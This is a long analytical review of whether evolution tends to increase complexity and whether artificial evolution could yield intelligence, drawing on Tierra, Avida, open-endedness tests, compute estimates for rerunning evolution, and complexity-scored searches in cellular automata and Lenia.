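McShea (2005) later argued that complexity should tend to rise even without selection, because the parts of an organism accumulate different variations and so become less alike. If two identical vertebrae each randomly lengthen or shorten by a tenth of a millimetre at every step, they will typically differ by about 1.4 millimetres after 100 steps. The animal then scores higher on McShea's measure, although its back works no better.

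With the philosopher Robert Brandon, McShea developed this idea into the "zero-force evolutionary law", which holds that diversity and complexity tend to increase where there is variation and heredity but no selection or constraint. This tendency applies to lineages at any level of complexity, unlike drift away from a lower limit on complexity, so McShea counts any trend that results as driven. Both of McShea's tests detect only a bias towards increases, so neither can show whether the bias comes from this tendency or from selection.

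Selection can also cancel the tendency, so McShea is unsure whether it produces an actual trend. The mammal backbones mostly did not change significantly over 30 million years, which suggests that something often does cancel it. If the law is right, mutating organisms without selecting among them is enough to raise this kind of complexity, which is a good reason not to expect intelligence from it.

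### A proposed law of nature

In 2023, Wong and colleagues proposed a law of increasing functional information, in which selection is essential. Under this law, a system's functional information increases when many of its configurations undergo selection for some function. Functional information measures how rare the system's level of performance is. They apply the law to stars and minerals as well as life, counting persistence as a function. For example, about 20 minerals condensed near ageing stars, while Earth now has more than 5,900, because new conditions kept producing new minerals and the stable ones lasted.

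The law does not imply that organisms become more complicated. Wong and colleagues note that genomes may shrink where resources are scarce or fast copying is an advantage, and that an organism may lose functions while its functional information for the selected function increases. Both the loss of the gut in tapeworms and the evolution of larger brains in mammals could fit the law.

This makes the law hard to refute, especially while nobody can calculate functional information for most evolving systems. Wong and colleagues do suggest a test on Titan, a moon of Saturn, where sunlight breaks down methane. Graphene on the surface could store the hydrogen this releases and help to rebuild the methane, so finding graphene there might indicate that selection favours chemistry that sustains itself. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for it. But graphene might form there just because the conditions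 suit it, and finding it would not measure functional information.

Root-Bernstein (2024) criticised the proposal in a letter to the same journal, *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that complexity can increase while simple things remain everywhere, and that their view does not centre on humans. The first point is sound and resembles Bedau's defence of the arrow of complexity, but it means the stable minimum can no longer count as evidence against the law. Hazen and Wong made their case at greater length in *Time's Second Arrow* (February 2026). A review on the commentary site Integral World called the idea exciting but said it needed much more scrutiny than talk of a new law of nature might suggest.

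### Evidence from a single planet

Even if nobody knows whether complexity tends to rise, evolution did produce human intelligence, which seems to show that a similar search could do it again. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute this argument to Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec compared it to birds showing that heavy things could fly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument also assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

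Human-level intelligence might arise on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Anyone who asks how often it arises must live on a planet where it did, so we cannot tell which is true just from the fact that it arose on Earth.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence in some other way. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people and know nothing else. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so heads and tails remain equally likely. On the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads.

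Under the self-indication assumption, intelligence being common becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as its being rare, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. The same assumption also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if one gives that any initial probability above zero. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find such conclusions objectionable, and then examine what the evidence supports under the self-sampling assumption alone.

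Their best evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability. The selection effect guarantees that each step towards humans happened at least once, but not that anything similar happened on another branch. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) also argues that only steps off our own ancestral line can count as probable, and suggests looking at octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are a third case.

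This is good evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals isn't a fluke, but it has gaps:

- Octopus or crow brains may work in a way that cannot scale up to human abilities, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to other subjects.
- The luck may have come earlier, in something that all these animals inherited. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Neurons, by Shulman and Bostrom's account, evolved only once.
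- Human-level intelligence itself has appeared only once. That may be because the first species to reach it takes over, as humans did, and prevents any others from following.

None of these animals was selected for complexity itself, so their convergence supports using a search like natural selection rather than one that maximises a complexity score.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. The physicist Brandon Carter saw no reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet. If that time were much shorter, we would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that we live on one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time.

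The same dates limit how much luck was involved. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that a planet would normally run out of time before it happened. On the few planets where all n steps happen, the chance that they are complete within the first fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. For the Earth, f is about 0.8. With seven steps the chance is 0.8⁷, or 21%, the figure the economist Robin Hanson obtained. With a hundred steps it is about one in five billion. The Earth's history could therefore include several such flukes, but not hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably no more than one happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

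*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes Carter's conclusion. It proposes that there may have been no improbable steps, and that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface took a long time to become suitable for each new form of life. *Evolution in the Multiverse*, however, expects artificial life to face its own mixture of easy and hard steps. If so, a simulation might stall for a very long time at a stage nobody had recognised as hard.

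Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not "cripple" the evolutionary argument, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) agrees. Their conclusion seems right, but Shulman and Bostrom also say that, under the self-sampling assumption, the evidence remains consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

### The cost of running evolution again

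If intelligence did not evolve by fluke, a computer could in principle repeat the process. Researchers estimate how many floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications) this would take.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of animal neural activity in one year. They assumed 10¹⁹ living insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes from about one operation per second in very abstract models to about 10¹⁰ in very detailed ones. The simulation must also run a billion times faster than real time. They put the result at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although the figures they list give about 10³⁴ at the low end. At 10³⁴ operations per second, the year-long run would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

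Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached nearly the same total while estimating the computation needed to train AI that could transform the economy. Cotra assumed that about 10¹⁶ seconds had passed since the first neurons evolved, and that an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at once, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performed 10⁴ operations per second. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra called this the "evolution anchor" and gave it only 10% of the weight in the final forecast, with most of the rest on ways to train AI that need less computation.

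Both totals cover only the activity of nervous systems, leaving out the evolution of life before neurons and the bodies and surroundings in which animals succeeded or failed. Cotra notes that for very small animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the neurons. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) focuses on the computation needed to simulate the environment, which already existed in nature. Shulman and Bostrom agree that simulating a physically realistic world would take far more computation, but doubt that evolving intelligence requires one.

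A designer could also save a great deal of computation. Evolution did not aim at intelligence, and much of its selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than necessary, and that survival is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so the totals are only a very loose guide to what an efficient search would need.

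*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects objections in both directions. One critic thinks Cotra left out the computation needed to search for the right brain architecture, while another thinks evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the anchor deserves only 3% of the weight. The report also discusses an upper limit based on energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and a billion years of sunlight falling on the Earth would supply enough for about 10⁵⁴ erasures at room temperature. This limit covers bodies and environments as well as brains, but it is far too high because almost none of that energy did useful computing.

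All these figures are also based on the assumption that rerunning evolution on one Earth would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one such planet in a million, a reliable rerun would take about a million times as many operations, or 10⁴⁷ on Cotra's estimate.

The research organisation Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run in mid-2026. Companies often do not disclose such figures, and Poleg's *Frontier training compute* warns that estimates for recent models may change. Cotra's total is about 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the gap would take about twenty years to close, but the pace may not last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that much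 larger runs would tie up a company's chips for months, and that for a time companies got comparable gains more cheaply by further training existing models to reason.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the site would need about two trillion years to perform 10⁴¹.

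Today's language models became broadly capable with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation, but they learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. Their success is therefore weak evidence about how much computation a search starting from simple organisms would need.

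## Evolving computer programs with no complexity goal

Evolution on the scale of the Earth is far too large to rerun, but researchers have run much smaller versions in computers since the early 1990s. The organisms are mostly programs that copy themselves, and no formula scores them for complexity. Unlike a palaeontologist, an experimenter can repeat a run many times and save every ancestor.

### Tierra's parasites

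In Tierra, programs compete for memory and processor time. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. The shared memory, or "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program, or "creature", owns a block of it that other creatures can read and run but not overwrite. The computer runs each creature briefly in turn. Once the soup is 80% full, a "reaper" removes creatures, generally the oldest first, although creatures that make errors are removed sooner. Mutations come from random changes to the memory and mistakes in copying.

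Ray wrote the ancestor by hand. It has 80 instructions and can do nothing except copy itself. Some of its instructions have no effect when they run and serve only as markers. One pattern of four markers shows where the creature begins, another where it ends, and another where its copying routine starts. To reproduce, the ancestor

1. finds its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length;
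2. claims a free block of memory of that length;
3. finds the copying routine by its markers and uses it to copy the instructions one at a time;
4. releases the copy, which begins to run as a separate creature.

A single mutation can turn the markers of the copying routine into the markers for the end. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only the first 45. The offspring has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. But it also searches the surrounding memory for the routine, and if a complete creature lies within a few hundred instructions, the offspring uses that creature's routine to copy itself. Ray called such creatures parasites. They have little more than half as many instructions to copy as complete creatures do, and they usually appear within the first few million instructions of a run.

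In response, some creatures with 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, until a parasite with 51 instructions overcame it. Next, "hyper-parasites" evolved and drove the parasites extinct. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite spends the rest of its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. Creatures that could reproduce only beside others of their kind then replaced the hyper-parasites, and cheats with 27 instructions evolved to exploit them. All this took about a billion executed instructions.

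In a run of 15 billion instructions, a creature evolved that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, so it spent less time on the steps that control the loop. Programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling. Ray had planned none of this, although the rule that creatures may run each other's code made parasites possible. Everything that evolved was a way for creatures to copy themselves more efficiently or by exploiting other creatures.

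### Longer programs, but seldom more complex ones

When Ray gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, their lengths stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Russell Standish measured whether such programs were more complex or just longer.

Standish took the creatures from one long Tierra run and set them against each other in pairs. Two programs count as equivalent if they behave identically in these contests, and a creature is more complex when fewer programs of its length are equivalent to it. If 10 of a creature's 80 positions could hold any instruction without changing its behaviour, its complexity would be 70 instructions. That is 350 bits, because Tierra has 32 kinds of instruction and each takes 5 bits. The ancestor's measured complexity was almost exactly 350 bits.

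The run lasted six billion instructions and produced 26 distinct kinds of creature, counting the ancestor. None of the others was as complex as the ancestor. Their lengths reached 526 instructions, but the extra length was mostly junk. One creature with 397 instructions had a complexity of 34, and one with 155 had a complexity of 5. The last new kind to appear had a complexity of 26.

Standish then looked for a better incentive in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, making a creature's processor time proportional to its length raised to some power. If the power is 0, every creature gets the same time, and evolution reduces the ancestor to something very simple. If it is 1, length doesn't slow copying, and creatures grow until one occupies more than half the memory and has no room to copy itself. At a power of 0.96, a creature twice as long as another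 gets 1.95 times as much processor time, so it copies itself about 3% more slowly.

The best run used this setting, and four of its 36 kinds of creature were more complex than the ancestor, one of them nearly twice as complex. Three appeared in the first 50 million instructions and the fourth after 4.1 billion. Only simple creatures arose in the remaining 5.9 billion instructions. Standish described this as a small pilot study and saw no open-ended growth in it.

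That run took its random numbers from unpredictable physical events inside the computer. Standish suspected that an ordinary pseudorandom generator would cap complexity, for the same reason that the complexity of a deterministic program grows only logarithmically. The results from the two kinds of randomness probably did not differ significantly. The cap can hardly have mattered, because Tierra's own code is far longer than the measured complexity of any creature.

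Standish also suggested looking at the whole ecosystem, since on Earth the network of relations between organisms seems to have grown in complexity more clearly than the organisms themselves. Ray's parasites and hyper-parasites fit that idea, but there is no good theory of how to measure an ecosystem's complexity.

### Avida and what its environment offers

A creature in Tierra has little to gain beyond copying itself faster and exploiting its neighbours. In Avida, organisms can also earn extra processor time by reading in numbers and outputting the correct result of a logic function on them. They live on a grid with room for 3,600, and each new organism replaces a neighbour or its own parent.

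Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, used Avida to test the claim that physical complexity, roughly the number of sites in a genome that matter for survival, rises in a fixed environment. They held the genome at 100 instructions and began with an ancestor made mostly of nonsense code. Physical complexity rose in steps as the organisms acquired new abilities. In one step, it went from roughly 49 instructions to 55 over about 200 generations. The measured value often overshot just after a new type took over, before its copies had time to vary, and then fell back a little.

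They also argued that the rise was inevitable. A mutation that destroys useful information lowers an organism's fitness, so selection removes it, while a mutation that adds useful information spreads. The argument requires a large asexual population, an unchanging environment, and organisms whose success depends only on their own genomes. Tierra does not meet the last condition, because a parasite's success depends on its hosts.

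A mutation could still lower physical complexity by letting an organism do the same job with fewer instructions. The argument rules this out only by assuming that the population is already at equilibrium. Even where physical complexity keeps rising, it has a ceiling, which in this experiment was 100 instructions. Adami and colleagues themselves say that simple environments produce only simple genomes.

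### The hardest function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked how Avida's organisms evolve the ability to perform a difficult function. They chose EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs 1 where the bits match and 0 where they differ. The only logic instruction available is NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, more than any other function of one or two inputs.

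The experimenters rewarded nine functions. Performing one multiplied an organism's processor time by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NANDs the function requires, so the simplest doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine got 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Each population evolved for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

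| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed because selection did not favor the simpler functions on which EQU was built. They did not lack attempts, since on average they tried about 21 million different genomes, against 12 million when all nine functions earned a reward. In one successful population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

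The mutation just before EQU appeared disabled the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. When the experimenters reversed that mutation in the new program, EQU disappeared. Only two organisms ever had the damaged genome, and the final population descended from them. A search that discarded every candidate with a lower score would have lost this path, and Stanley and colleagues complain that most evolutionary algorithms search this way.

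### Whether the rewards are an objective

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions on the way to a complex one. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features grow out of simpler ones that were already useful. This is a convincing defence of the theory, but the experiment is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that evolution will find intelligence without guidance, because the experimenters chose the tasks and set rewards that rose with difficulty. When they rewarded only the complex function, it did not evolve.

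The rewards still differ from an ordinary objective, for which the computer would rank the organisms and pick the best. Here the organisms have to copy themselves, and one that copies quickly can outcompete one that calculates better. The experimenters also didn't need to get the series of rewards exactly right, since no single simpler function was necessary for EQU. It evolved in 124 of the 360 populations with an incomplete set of rewards (34%), compared with 23 of the 50 with the full set (46%).

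The table of rewards seems to be a partial objective, and a finite one. The population that Lenski and colleagues studied in detail eventually performed all nine rewarded functions, and after that an organism could gain only by copying itself more efficiently. Standish describes the approach as artificially increasing the complexity of the environment.

Digital organisms sometimes evolve behaviour that nobody rewarded directly. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) evolved them in environments where good decisions depended on past experience. Organisms in one population evolved a way to count their steps, which helped their fitness only indirectly. The result is surprising, but counting steps solves only one kind of problem.

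### Tests for open-endedness

Tierra and Avida both produce a burst of new organisms and then run out of new ones. In the 1990s, Bedau, Packard and others developed evolutionary activity statistics to detect this without relying on an observer's impressions. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) explains the method and applies it to a newer system.

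The experimenter first decides what counts as a component, such as a gene, an individual or a species. A component gains one point for each time step it exists and loses all its points if it disappears. If three genes have existed for 5, 3 and 1 steps, the total activity is 9. If the second then disappears while the others survive another step, the total becomes 6 + 2 = 8.

A rising total is not enough, because ten genes that persisted forever without changing would add ten points at every step. The test also runs a "shadow" of the simulation, in which births and deaths happen at the same times but to randomly chosen components. Subtracting the shadow's activity shows how much persistence is due to selection rather than luck. Finally, new components must keep becoming significant by this standard. Bedau and colleagues classified systems as having no adaptive activity, bounded activity or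 unbounded activity.

The test classified the fossil record as unbounded, but not two simulations, Bugs and Evita. Evita is a relative of Tierra without the parasites. The first artificial system to pass was Geb, in which agents controlled by neural networks face selection only from one another. Channon (2006), who built Geb, then looked for weaknesses in the test and mainly criticized its comparison with the shadow. Geb also passed a revised version of the test.

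Packard and colleagues report Channon's later finding that the complexity of Geb's most complex individual rises only logarithmically as the size of the world and the maximum size of the networks increase together. Making both a thousand times larger adds only about ten times as much complexity as doubling them. Passing the test also shows nothing about what the agents can do, because it measures how long their components last.

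De Pinho and Sinapayen tested the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents move about a grid, eat each other and clone themselves. Its genes are values of inherited traits, such as a speed of 3. In 20 runs of two million steps, total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. After the comparison with the shadow, no run passed, and almost no new genes became significant. They judged the curves by eye, and they note that the system might do better if individuals or species were the components.

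The MODES toolbox, by Emily Dolson and colleagues, measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity as separate signs of open-endedness. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related in a simulation of many-celled organisms, and sometimes moved in different directions. Researchers have applied MODES to several kinds of system, though *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* describes its use as limited to specific ones.

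Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that any fixed measure can capture open-ended evolution. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) restates their reason, which is that a measure depends on a model of how the system behaves, and a truly open-ended system will eventually behave in ways the model does not cover. Someone who counted types of gene in Tierra, for example, would record the first parasite as one more short program and miss the new relationship between creatures. This is a strong objection to using a test to certify a system as open-ended once and for all. It is a weaker objection to using a test to find failures, since a system that shows no change by any available measure has probably stopped changing.

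Arend Hintze's model has the opposite problem, because it appears to pass while doing nothing of interest. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) explains that each agent starts in the middle of a grid and follows a genome made up of left, right and forward moves. An agent earns points for every square it crosses, but fewer the more agents cross that square. If four agents cross a square, each earns a quarter of what a lone visitor would, so agents do best by going where others don't.

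The compressed size of the genomes grew exponentially, and separate runs became increasingly different. Hintze claimed that the model met every condition earlier work had proposed for open-ended evolution, but conceded that the evolved behaviour was underwhelming and concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity. Compressed size was a poor measure of complexity, because a long list of arbitrary turns compresses badly and so scores high.

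Taylor denies that the model meets the conditions and diagnoses a different problem. Each gene always means the same move, and the world has no physics through which moves could combine into something new, so the agents can only find more paths. In Taylor's terms, the model explores a space of possibilities but can never open up a new one. Taylor seems right about the model, but that doesn't answer Hintze's complaint about the conditions, which were loose enough for a researcher in the field to think that wandering paths satisfied them.

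### Copying from random code, and larger worlds

Ray wrote the self-copying ancestor that Tierra started from, and the experimenters who used Avida also wrote theirs. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed in *Computational Life* that self-copying programs can also arise from random code. They filled a memory with short random strings, repeatedly joined two of them end to end, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves again. They did not score the programs or supply an ancestor. In many runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners appeared and soon took over. The result depended on the programming language, and no self-copying programs emerged in one very minimal language. In these experiments, no one had to write the first self-copying program, but the only ability that emerged was the one Ray had built into Tierra's ancestor.

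Other researchers have instead made the worlds bigger. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with more than 60,000 agents at once on a grid of about a million cells. Each agent has a neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 weights, which change only by mutation when passed from parent to child. The network has no memory, so an agent responds only to what it senses at that moment. Agents need water, energy and "biomass" to survive and reproduce, and they receive no other reward.

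On a map with a beach, agents that could sense only themselves and their own cell wandered out of the water, could not find their way back, and died. Their biomass stayed on the land, and the population in the water slowly starved. In one typical run, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. When agents also had a compass, some evolved to walk inland, eat the remains and return to the water.

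This foraging evolved more reliably on larger grids. When agents had a compass, it evolved in all four runs at each of the three largest grid sizes, in three of four on a grid 128 cells wide, and in two of four on a grid 64 cells wide. Without a compass, it evolved in only one run, on the largest grid. In runs on an ocean map, agents that could see their surroundings moved less, ate more and attacked less often than blind ones. About 75% of the sighted agents' attacks killed another agent.

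Bejjani and colleagues suggest that larger and richer worlds may offer a natural route to increasingly intelligent agents. Their results support the narrower claim that some behaviour evolves reliably only in large enough populations. In their compass example, the agents had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population stayed largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps. The designers had also chosen the senses and actions that made each behaviour possible.

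The compass seems to have worked mainly by making a simple rule possible. On an island, or on a strip of land with water on either side, walking straight east or west always leads back to water, and every population with a compass survived there. No such rule works around a lake or a channel, and three of the eight populations died out. Each population started from random networks and evolved on only one map, so even the successes show adaptation to that map rather than an ability to cope with a new one.

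## Selecting patterns for their complexity

None of the evolving programs and agents described so far was rewarded for complexity. Other researchers have taken the proposal more literally, writing a formula for complexity and searching for whatever scores highest. Most of them work with cellular automata and search over update rules. A computer runs each rule, scores the resulting pattern, and keeps the rules with the best scores.

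### Compression and prediction

The most obvious complexity score is how badly a pattern compresses. Cisneros and colleagues ran each of the 256 elementary cellular automata for 512 steps from a single live cell, then compressed the final row with the method that zip files use. The compressed lengths fell into clusters that roughly matched Wolfram's four classes, but the six highest-scoring rules all produced disordered patterns. The rules with travelling structures scored in the middle, a problem that *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA* (2025) also notes.

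A search could aim for intermediate lengths instead, but these may come either from a rule that builds structures or from one whose disorder has so far spread over only part of the grid.

Cisneros and colleagues therefore also measured how much of a pattern survives. They took two states from the same run, compressed them separately and then joined end to end, and calculated

μ = [C(earlier) + C(later)] / C(both joined),

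where C is the compressed length. If the two states take 300 bytes each and 400 bytes together, μ is 1.5, because the compressor can reuse pieces of one in describing the other. If they have nothing in common, μ is about 1. The winners were rules that leave every cell as it is or shift the whole row sideways, since nothing preserves a pattern better. Rules with complex structures came out on top only after Cisneros and colleagues added a condition that the compressed length had to grow by some minimum during the run.

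Ordinary compressors read a single line of symbols, so they miss much of the structure in a two-dimensional grid. Cisneros and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to predict each cell's state from the cells around it, using the grid at one moment. They then tested it on the same grid some steps later and divided the training error by the test error. If disorder is spreading, the test error is much larger and the score is low. If the same kinds of structure persist, the two errors are similar and the score stays near 1.

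*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2022) reports a test of this on 500 random rules with three states per cell. Five people voted on which rules produced visible, non-trivial structures, and 46 rules won a majority. With the best settings, the ten highest-scoring rules were all among the 46, and the top hundred contained 41 of them. A simpler predictor, which only counts how often each neighbourhood surrounds each state, ranked the rules about as well as a random ordering.

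The network's score looks less impressive as a way of sorting rules into interesting and uninteresting. It correctly classified 95.3% of the 150 rules held back for testing (about 143), compared with 91.3% (about 137) for compressed length and 90% (135) for calling every rule uninteresting. Cisneros and colleagues also chose this ratio over other formulas because it did best on the labelled rules, so the measure was mildly tuned to favoured examples.

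They describe the score as a measure of growing complexity, but it seems closer to a measure of persistence. A pattern that froze would score exactly 1, because the network would keep making the same errors, and a pattern that settled into something easier to predict would score more than 1.

Cisneros and colleagues drew rules at random, ranked them and examined the top of the list. If every entry in a rule's table is equally likely to lead to each state, more than 99% of rules produce only disorder. They therefore first chose at random what share of entries would lead to each state, which raised the proportion of interesting rules to about 10%. Among the 30 best of 2,500 three-state rules, some emitted gliders, small structures that travel across the grid, and others had cell-like clusters that interacted and produced copies of themselves. The Game of Life also ranked in the top 1% when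 runs that froze were excluded.

As a next step, they suggest giving more computing resources to the parts of a system that score best. They hope this could avoid the narrowness of systems trained for one task, because there would be no objective function. But allocating computing resources by score is still an objective, even though it doesn't specify a task.

### Distance from the Game of Life

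*Search of Complex Binary Cellular Automata Using Behavioral Metrics* (López-González and Rueda-Toicen, 2014) searches for rules that behave like the Game of Life, an automaton that people already agree is complex, instead of trying to define complexity.

They reduced each rule to a logical formula and treated its operations as signs of behaviour, with OR standing for growth, AND for decrease and XOR for chaos. This let them calculate what percentage of a rule's updates were growing, decreasing, chaotic or stable, both across all 512 possible neighbourhoods and in runs from random starting grids. In the Game of Life, 68% of the possible neighbourhoods count as chaotic, but 75% of the updates in runs count as decreasing. They suspect that complex behaviour comes from islands of chaos surrounded by decrease. They scored each rule by the distance between its eight percentages and those of the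 Game of Life, with lower scores being better.

An evolutionary algorithm with a population of 20 rules ran for 5,000 generations and produced about 10,000 different rules. López-González and Rueda-Toicen inspected the 1,000 closest to the Game of Life and found 300 with gliders, repeating patterns or other interesting behaviour. They did not inspect random rules for comparison, so it is hard to say how much using distance from the Game of Life helped find interesting ones.

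The most striking of the 300 rules contains a pattern that had copied itself after 91 steps. That rule's distance from the Game of Life is 21.3, while the three other rules presented in detail are closer, at 9.3, 13.7 and 19.1. This suggests a problem with the method, since its best possible result is the Game of Life itself, which was already known, and the search is useful only insofar as it finds something different.

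### Scoring pictures and films of Lenia

Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life in which a cell can hold any value from 0 to 1. At each step, a growth function raises or lowers each cell's value based on a weighted average of the cells around it. The set of weights is called a kernel. Smooth, creature-like blobs often form, and people have catalogued more than 500 kinds.

Jain, Shrestha and Nichele (2023), in *Capturing Emerging Complexity in Lenia*, evolved kernels using three scores. The first is the standard deviation of the number of live cells across a series of frames. The second rewards variation in the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it. The third counts live cells in the rebuilt images. The autoencoder's error worked poorly alone, but the other two scores rose over the generations, and the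 best configurations reached about 436 and 500.

These numbers are low for a board of 64 by 64 cells. A board that alternated between completely full and completely empty would have counts of 4,096 and 0, with a standard deviation of 2,048, higher than any pattern that Jain and colleagues evolved.

The most informative experiment of this kind is by Adachi, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Flow-Lenia.png*. Flow-Lenia is a version of Lenia in which the values are amounts of matter. Matter flows from cell to cell, but the update rule doesn't create or destroy any. Adachi and colleagues scored its patterns by saving them as PNG images, a lossless format, and measuring how small the files were. Their formula is

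F = (1/(S + 1)) Σ |C(x, s) − T|, with s running from 0 to S.

Here C(x, s) is the compressed size of pattern x as a fraction of its uncompressed size, after the image has been shrunk by half s times, and T is a target the experimenter chooses. The search looks for patterns with a low F, meaning that this fraction is close to T at every scale. With S = 4, it checks the full image and four smaller versions, the smallest 16 cells wide. Flow-Lenia tends to make round patterns, which look more complex on a square grid than they are, so Adachi and colleagues first redrew each image in polar coordinates.

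The search began with 50 random sets of Flow-Lenia parameters. The program ran each set for 2,000 steps on a 256 by 256 grid and scored only the final state. Sets with better scores were more likely to become parents, whose parameters the program mixed and mutated. This went on for 50 generations.

The random starting patterns scored around 0.4. When the target was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, the population's scores shifted until they centred on it. Targets of 0 and 1 were out of reach, and the search got only as far as about 0.21 and 0.62. Patterns evolved for higher targets also looked more intricate. A complexity score can therefore steer a search quite precisely, within the range the simulated world allows.

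When the target was 1 and only the full-size image counted, evolution produced a fine, even grain, which Adachi and colleagues interpret as Flow-Lenia's best approximation of pure noise. From further away, the grain looks uniform and compresses well. When all five scales counted, larger structures formed on top of the grain.

Counting several scales clearly improved the results, but I doubt that it removes the preference for noise. Suppose an image is pure static, with each pixel an independent random shade of grey stored in 8 bits. If each halving of the image averages neighbouring pixels, the shades become more alike, and an ideal compressor would need about 7.3, 6.3, 5.3 and 4.3 bits per pixel for the four smaller versions. Static would then score about 0.78 on average over the five scales, well above the 0.62 that Flow-Lenia reached. If so, structures scored highest partly because Flow-Lenia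 cannot make true static.

The choice of scale matters in ordinary cellular automata too. Cisneros repeatedly replaced blocks of cells with single larger cells. After a few rounds, many rules that looked interesting at the original scale had no visible structure left.

Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, scored whole simulations instead of final states, using the size of each simulation's video file. Matter in their worlds tended to move quickly and chaotically at first, then settle into larger, more stable patterns, which in long runs broke up into fast-moving fragments. The organised middle stage compressed better than the chaotic first and last stages, so a search for the largest file would favour the wrong stages.

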